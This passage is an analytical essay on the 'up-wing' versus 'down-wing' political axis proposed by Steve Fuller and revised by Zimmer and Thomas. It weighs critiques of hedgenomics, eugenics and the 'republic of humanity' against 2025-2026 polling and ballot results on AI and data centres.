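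The difference from libertarianism matters most for "morphological freedom", the right to take whatever form one wishes as long as others can do the same. Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president as a transhumanist in 2016, included it in the Transhumanist Bill of Rights that he took to the Capitol in December 2015. Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, argues that the idea fits the welfare state better than libertarianism, although it sounds libertarian. John Locke based the social contract on the rough natural equality of human beings, who all have strengths and weaknesses and so need one another. Enhancement would upset that equality. The welfare state rests instead on pooled risk. The healthy may fall sick and the rich may become poor, so everyone has a reason to pay in.

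People who experiment on their own bodies would need such a pool, because some experiments would leave them disabled. Fuller thinks a universal basic income could give them starting capital, and they could abandon a form of life that failed, much as bankruptcy lets people escape their debts.

Fuller imagines a thousand uploaded minds sharing one computer to save energy and beginning to acquire one another's memories. He suggests that they might have to share political representation too, and borrows a rule from the British pop charts, which counted 100 streams of a song as one download. Few libertarians would want a freedom that gave 100 uploaded minds the same single vote as one person with a biological body.

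Fuller's more immediate reason for keeping the welfare state is inequality. On the FUTURES Podcast, he called it one of transhumanism's two most serious ethical problems and said that without some kind of welfare state, the movement might only exaggerate existing differences.

### Hedgenomics and the ownership of genes

In their 2014 book, Fuller and Lipinska propose to meet this danger with an equal "right to enhance", which David and Meredith see as replacing the left's older emphasis on welfare as protection. They pair this right with "hedgenomics", in which people who share a genetic condition pool their resources. Suppose a few thousand people carry a rare variant that a drug company wants to study. Each has little bargaining power alone, and the company may take their samples and keep the profit, but as a group they could set terms for the research and share what it earned.

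David and Meredith say only that this "may or may not work", and note that it imitates the vulture funds whose influence Fuller and Lipinska want to limit. They also doubt that citizens could steer research well by investing their money and their bodies, since some know much more about the science than others.

David and Meredith's sharper objection is to the legal basis of hedgenomics. Fuller and Lipinska would extend intellectual property over the human genome as a defence against private ownership, and would abolish the distinction between invention and discovery. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2013, when it ruled that a company could not patent a human gene merely by isolating it. David and Meredith ask why anyone should call genes intellectual property if they pass directly into the public domain. A group can charge for the use of its genes only if it can exclude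 others, which it cannot do once the genes are in the public domain. Hedgenomics seems to need exclusive ownership, while the defence against corporations points to the public domain.

### Eugenics and human experiments

Fuller and Lipinska also want to recover parts of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing what its members inherit. In his 2016 article, Fuller points out that eugenics was a staple of progressive social policy in the early twentieth century. He thinks molecular biologists have since returned to its agenda in more nuanced terms, increasingly under the name of transhumanism. David and Meredith allow that someone might reject the oppressive and murderous forms of eugenics and still promote liberating ones, but add that people still disagree about where to draw the line between them.

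Eugenics also did harm outside Nazi Germany. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, and many progressives supported these laws in the hope of reducing poverty and disease. This raises a difficulty for Fuller's rule about coercion. The officials had stated a positive goal, but others could judge them by it only after the operations. An individual right to refuse, which libertarians already insist on, would have protected the victims.

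The blog post *Was Nazi Evil Unique?*, on Utopia or Dystopia, accuses Fuller of wanting to rehabilitate the Nazis as forerunners of transhumanist politics. Its evidence is a passage from Fuller's book *Humanity 2.0* about envisaging "a transformation in the normative image of Nazi Germany", like the one that the French Revolution underwent. Fuller could be predicting this change rather than wishing for it, and he adds that the task is not easy. But he also writes that the deaths of people with first-hand experience of Nazism have helped the change along, without mentioning that they were the people best placed to object to it.

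In a review on Utopia or Dystopia, the same blogger found *The Proactionary Imperative* more humane but too confident about genetics. Thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, and altering them may raise the risk of another condition, perhaps schizophrenia. Few parents would take that chance except to prevent a serious disease. The blogger also faults the book for saying little about protecting children, given that eugenics has historically been about reproduction.

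In his essay on the republic of humanity, Fuller argues that ethics boards worry more about their institutions' liability than about what volunteers want. He would relax their rules so that consenting adults could join risky studies that would otherwise endanger animals and produce results that may not apply to humans. The blogger replies that Fuller assumes, without showing, that looser rules would speed up medicine, and that if he were right, the Soviet Union should have been among the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet Union was also poorer and more secretive than its rivals, but Fuller does need to give some evidence of the benefit. He acknowledged on the FUTURES Podcast that there might be "a lot of carnage along the way", and said that transhumanists should admit this and take the risks themselves.

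### The Republic of Humanity

Fuller's most radical proposal would change who has rights. In the same essay, he suggests that belonging to *Homo sapiens* may be neither sufficient nor necessary for being "human". He prefers the model of a republic, whose citizens recognise one another as equals and whose newcomers earn their place. Animals and machines could join by passing a test that does not depend on what they are made of. His prototype is Alan Turing's test, in which a questioner judges a hidden respondent by its answers alone. In *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?*, Fuller calls his version "Turing Test 2.0" and says it would admit any being, including a computer, that met the criteria.

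A "Welfare State 2.0" would help candidates for membership by paying for "uplift", the science-fiction writer David Brin's word for raising animals to the point where they can deal with humans as equals. Fuller compares it to compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination. He would admit new members in stages, as the European Union does. He criticizes animal rights campaigners who stop short of this. The lawyer Steven Wise sued in December 2013 for the liberty of four captive chimpanzees, but asked only to move them to a sanctuary. Fuller calls this kind of right "a state of protected dependency" because the animals would owe nothing in return.

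Thomas takes a much darker view of the plan. In his account, humans, animals and machines could all be admitted to the republic or expelled from it. He quotes Fuller's claim that a being's "capacity for self-assertion against a countervailing force" shows it is worthy of rights, and that such a being leaves its mark instead of adapting. Thomas says that beings that fail this test become susceptible to "necronomics", an economics that seeks the most social value from "death making". He concludes that people who aren't at the top of the hierarchy would have no right to exist.

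Thomas cites Fuller's 2019 book *Nietzschean Meditations*, but Fuller had used nearly the same words about self-assertion in the earlier essay, at the end of an argument about animals. He explains there why republics ask their citizens to do national service, and concludes that animal "rights" are a euphemism until animals have the chance to prove themselves. The essay doesn't mention expelling or killing anyone. Thomas makes the link to necronomics in his own words, not through the phrases he quotes, which appear 35 pages apart.

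Fuller gave a gentler account of necronomics on the FUTURES Podcast. He said that people who could live for centuries might have a duty to make room for new generations with new ideas. He thought death should be "at least voluntary", but also said that not everyone would be allowed to live forever. He suggested sending those who insisted on it to colonise other planets.

So Thomas overstates the threat, but a milder version of his objection stands. Fuller writes that "every candidate being will need to earn the status of 'human'" by criteria that the existing members set. He doesn't explain what would happen to a person who failed, and he counts the rights of children and disabled people among the dependent rights that he thinks hardly deserve to be called rights. Under the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, nobody has to pass a test. Fuller regards this as defining humanity by heredity,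 but it also protects people whose governments might decide that they don't qualify.

Fuller's main safeguard is a right to privacy about one's origins, so that examiners would know a candidate's record but not whether the candidate was made of carbon or silicon. This would not prevent unfair questions, and Fuller would let the republic's existing citizens write the test. He says that tests of ability historically opened citizenship to people without inherited wealth. They sometimes did, but officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until 1965.

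## How has the idea been received, and does politics fit it?

The first academic reviewers doubted that the split Fuller described was new. In a 2016 symposium on *The Proactionary Imperative* in the journal *Sociology*, David and Meredith argue that left and right always contained this division. Romantic socialists such as William Morris disagreed with the technocratic Fabians. Syndicalists, who wanted workers to run industry through their unions, disagreed with Leninists, who wanted the state to run it. Whigs and Tories differed in similar ways on the nineteenth-century right. The left-right divide survived all these disagreements, so it could also survive a new one about technology.

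David and Meredith think economic growth repeatedly softened the class struggle, but that only an end to scarcity could finish it. From the early socialists to Harold Wilson, the British Labour leader who spoke of the "white heat" of technological change in 1963, people who promised more for everyone weakened the case for redistribution. Mass production made the left less demanding, while vaccines and better farming answered pessimists on the right who expected population to outrun food. But redesigning human bodies may divide people in ways that cheaper food never did, so this history can't rule out a different outcome. The reviewers praise the book's attempt to make enhancement fair but question the "imperative" in its title. Fuller and Lipinska describe four styles of playing God, and the reviewers reply that if people have options, none of them is compulsory.

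David Wood, the kind of reader Fuller hoped to recruit, agrees on his blog, dw2, that whether to embrace radical enhancement matters more than the left-right split. But he finds that up-wingers still divide into a right-leaning group, who admire free markets and want lower taxes, and a left-leaning group, who distrust corporations and want a welfare system. Wood puts himself nearer the second group and looks for policies that respect both. A coalition of the two would have to negotiate over these economic questions, which Fuller expects to fade.

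### The children at the science event

Fuller wrote his 2013 *Aeon* essay from the standpoint of a younger generation that he said took the new axis as a given. He and Emilie Whitaker, a researcher at the University of Salford, then tried to find out whether it did. In *Beyond Black and Green*, Whitaker describes their study for 12- to 16-year-olds, held at a science and technology event where more than 75 children took part. Some talked to the researchers in groups, and others wrote postcards from an imagined future and pinned them to a wall. The researchers recorded over six hours of discussion.

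The children's themes were mostly "green". They thought more about their own lifetimes and the Earth than about space. Whitaker reports two conversations at length. In one, three fifteen-year-old girls worried about climate change and the refugees it would create, and one called it "pretty arrogant" to imagine leaving on a spaceship. Yet they wanted scientists to use synthetic biology to repair the planet, and they saw no reason to treat nature and technology as opposites. They said nothing about rights for animals. In the other, four fourteen-year-old boys based their picture of the future on video games. They expected people to acquire artificial limbs and other augmentations, and one predicted that being normal would become taboo. He also noticed that the game he played had no National Health Service, so only the rich benefited.

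Neither group fits Fuller's scheme well. The girls were loyal to the Earth, which is a down-wing view, but were also enthusiastic about engineering it, which is an up-wing one. The boys accepted enhancement and then asked who could afford it, which is an old left-wing question.

Whitaker calls the work exploratory and presents only initial themes, without counting how many children held each view. The children had come to a science event, and the researchers used its talks and props to start the conversations. Such children are probably keener on technology than most, so their preference for green themes is more surprising and their lack of hostility to science is less surprising. Fuller also asked some of the questions himself. The study gives reason to doubt that young people already take the axis for granted, but it can't show how common either outlook is.

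### Zimmer's two ideas of life

Zimmer published the most ambitious revision of the axis in *Noema* magazine in June 2025. He begins with cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. According to the second law of thermodynamics, order tends to decay into sameness. Wiener asked how some systems resist this decay and proposed counting all of them as alive. By this definition, a bacterium, a forest and a computer network differ in complexity but not in kind, and humans no longer have a special status.

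Wiener's successors drew opposite lessons from this in the 1970s, when pollution and the first computer models of the world economy convinced many of them that civilisation was damaging the planet. Those who thought of life as a complex system concluded that people must demand less to keep the system in balance, while those who thought of life as information concluded that it could leave the Earth and eventually the body. Zimmer says the first group came to prize wisdom, which includes knowing the limits of one's understanding, and the second came to prize intelligence, which they think can grow without limit.

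Zimmer arranges the results on a seven-position scale. Effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, are at "Far Up", mainstream transhumanists are at "Up", and the Breakthrough Institute is at "Center Up". Green parties that favour shrinking the economy are at "Down", and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is at the far end. Zimmer fears both extremes because people at either end can regard human extinction as a service to life. He hopes for coalitions in the middle and, because his axis runs alongside the left-right one, wants people from both left and right to join them.

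Zimmer doesn't credit Fuller. He writes that FM-2030 was the first to propose the contrast, "as far as I am aware", and that he is giving it a new use. Fuller and Lipinska had paired "up" with transhumanism and "down" with posthumanism in 2014, eleven years earlier. Zimmer may well have reached the same pairing independently, since he argues from cybernetics and they argued from risk and theology.

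The meaning of "down-wing" began to change at once. Gardels, *Noema*'s editor-in-chief, describes Zimmer's down-wing in a companion piece, *The Clash Between Technology & Ecology*, as environmentalist "doomers" and regulators with an instinctive hostility to technology. Zimmer had used the word only for posthumanists. Few regulators are posthumanists; an official who limits a chemical to protect children, for example, is putting human beings first.

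### Thomas and the authoritarian right

Unlike Zimmer, Thomas credits Fuller and Lipinska with turning FM-2030's idea into a claim about present-day politics. In his 2025 article, he argues that up-wing thought has "aided extreme right wing formations" rather than rising above left and right. He groups its influence under hierarchy, exit and scale.

Scale means weighing present suffering against an immense future. Thomas cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for every second in which people fail to colonise our supercluster of galaxies. A war or a famine looks minor by comparison. Exit is the wish to escape the damage by rocket, by bunker or by founding private territories without democratic oversight. Hierarchy is the ranking of people by a narrow measure of intelligence, which Thomas connects with the return of eugenics. He thinks technology billionaires find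 all three appealing because each excuses them from obligations to everyone else.

One of his examples, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also supports Fuller's case. In 2012, Fuller conceded that the dispute over precaution was marginal to mainstream politics. Eleven years later, Andreessen, one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley, listed the precautionary principle among his "enemies", along with sustainability and limits to growth, and he went on to support Donald Trump.

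Thomas is more convincing about the powerful than about voters. He says himself that authoritarian politicians win support through nationalism, hostility to immigrants and promises of retribution, not through popular enthusiasm for transhumanism. Part of his case about Elon Musk's aims in government rests on an anonymous memorandum, which is weak evidence. He also treats "longtermists", who give great weight to the far future, as part of the same project as the accelerationists, although he notes that accelerationists despise them as doomers. Fuller's own plans for a larger welfare state show that an up-winger need not serve the right, even if the richest up-wingers now do.

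Thomas wants down-wingers to refuse the choice between up and down. He thinks their belief that everything is connected should make them distrust any division of politics into two. He also argues that a choice between progress and giving up technology leaves out power, justice and equality. This is sound advice for his allies, but it makes a down-wing party less likely, because the people best suited to lead one would reject the label.

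### Four meanings of "down"

Whether recent politics supports Fuller's idea depends on whose definition of "down" one uses. For example, the Associated Press interviewed a Minnesota truck driver for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) who fears that AI will take his job. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

| Writer | Who is "down"? | Does fear for his job make the driver "down"? |
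|---|---|---|
| FM-2030 | Nearly everyone in conventional politics | Yes, if all he wants is a better life within the present human condition |
| Fuller | Communitarians and traditionalists who respect natural limits | Only if he also thinks people should respect those limits |
| Zimmer | Posthumanists who put life as a whole before humanity | No |
| Thomas | Critical posthumanists concerned with complexity and environmental justice | No, though Thomas shares his worry about inequality |

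FM-2030's definition is too broad to test, because almost any voter confirms it. Zimmer's and Thomas's definitions are so narrow that hardly any voters qualify. Only Fuller's could describe a mass movement, and using it requires evidence of why people oppose a technology as well as evidence that they do.

### Opposition to AI across the parties

The politics of AI in 2025 and 2026 gives Fuller his best evidence so far. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 Americans by the polling centre AP-NORC. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it too slow. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither. These voters might listen to a new kind of party.

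They have also acted on their doubts. On the day of the November midterms, people in more than 40 localities voted on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI depends on. The industry won just one of these votes, according to Teale (2026) in *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, and that almost 20 of the votes were in Ohio, which Trump carried three times.

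The right has split much as Fuller's table predicts. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained in early 2025 that technology billionaires regard an ordinary person as "just a digital serf". That summer 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI, and Tech Brew (2025) described the Republicans' populist wing as increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley boosters. Gage writes of a "populist horseshoe" in which left-wing critics of AI companies and Trump's populist voters both oppose the technology investors. An alliance of communitarians and traditionalists would look much the same.

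The division also exists within conservative institutions. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) disagrees with his own magazine's executive director and with what he calls a developing consensus on the right against "AI doomerism". But Day worries because AI agents behave unreliably in digital systems on which electricity and much else depend. A person can hold that view without revering nature or objecting to improving on human beings.

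### Jobs, bills and power

Most of the other reasons people give are equally practical. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* likewise attributes the resistance to costs and noise rather than hostility to AI. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built locally and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. People can object to a local data centre without opposing AI, just as they can object to a landfill or motorway near their homes without opposing waste disposal or driving.

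Ecology does play some part. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger about pollution as well as bills, and to years of work by Black environmental organisers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that most Americans expect data centres to harm the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the previous year.

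The AP-NORC results suggest, however, that ecology is a poor basis for Fuller's coalition. About eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control, and the parties largely agree on both. But Democrats put more stress on the environment, while Republicans put more on economic growth and competition with China. Environmental concern, the part of the opposition closest to Fuller's Green pole, therefore most closely follows the old left-right divide. Keeping AI under human control is a better candidate for common ground, but a posthumanist who denies that humans should be masters of anything would have trouble supporting it.

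Meyerson (2026), in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, offers a rival explanation. He recalls that American populists in the late nineteenth century directed their anger at the owners of railways and steelworks, and that from the 1950s the right redirected it at liberal officials and professors. He thinks this anger is now returning to the economic elite, this time in technology. Gage's account fits this, because the left-wing populists she describes hold that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Meyerson therefore sees a revival of the left-right struggle over wealth, now over data centres.

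### A divided up-wing

Fuller's up-wing category fits politics less well than his down-wing category. Zimmer puts the effective accelerationists and the Future of Life Institute one step apart on the same side of his scale, but in practice they are opponents. The institute organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, whereas the accelerationists want no regulation.

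By 2026, people who build or finance AI were funding both sides of this dispute. Gage counts $72.3 million in election spending by political committees focused on AI. One network, with money from Andreessen and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Another, with money from the AI company Anthropic and its staff, wanted binding rules for the leading developers because advanced AI could be catastrophic.

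Fuller defines up-wingers by two traits, a wish to go beyond human limits and a readiness to take risks, and AI has separated them. Bostrom has the first trait without the second, so Fuller accuses him of reviving precaution. AI also roughly divides the two factions Fuller hoped to unite. Those who want experts to set rules for AI resemble his technocrats, and those who want the rules removed resemble his libertarians. The second Trump administration brought libertarian technologists into government, but Musk's best-known task there was to cut the civil service, where technocrats work.

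### Do attitudes to AI follow party lines?

If Fuller is right, a person's party should reveal little about their view of AI. That was nearly true in mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In 2021 and 2023, the share had been about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew.

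Since then a gap has opened in the other direction. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios Harris survey in which the two parties had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024 but were far apart by May 2026, with Republicans warming to the companies and Democrats turning against them. In July, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) described attitudes to data centres as more hostile and more polarised than six months earlier. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, says political affiliation made little difference to views of data centres, but AP-NORC's 22-point gap over the pace of AI is hard to dismiss. These surveys asked different questions and don't form a single series. Overall concern hardly moved, and Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 52 per cent in June.

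A change of government probably explains much of the movement. Trump's administration promotes AI, and his supporters have grown fonder of the companies while his opponents have grown more suspicious. Trust in regulators has shifted in a similar way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. The parties would be unlikely to swap convictions about human nature so quickly.

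The midterm results also suggest that voters may have cared about AI but still chosen by party. The network that wanted binding rules backed candidates in both parties, and Gage reports that its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. Left-wing populist groups targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

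Fuller's prediction also covers more than opinion about AI. To find down-wingers in the electorate, a pollster would have to ask the same people about AI, genetic enhancement, much longer lives and space settlement, then check whether their answers correlated more strongly with each other than with party.
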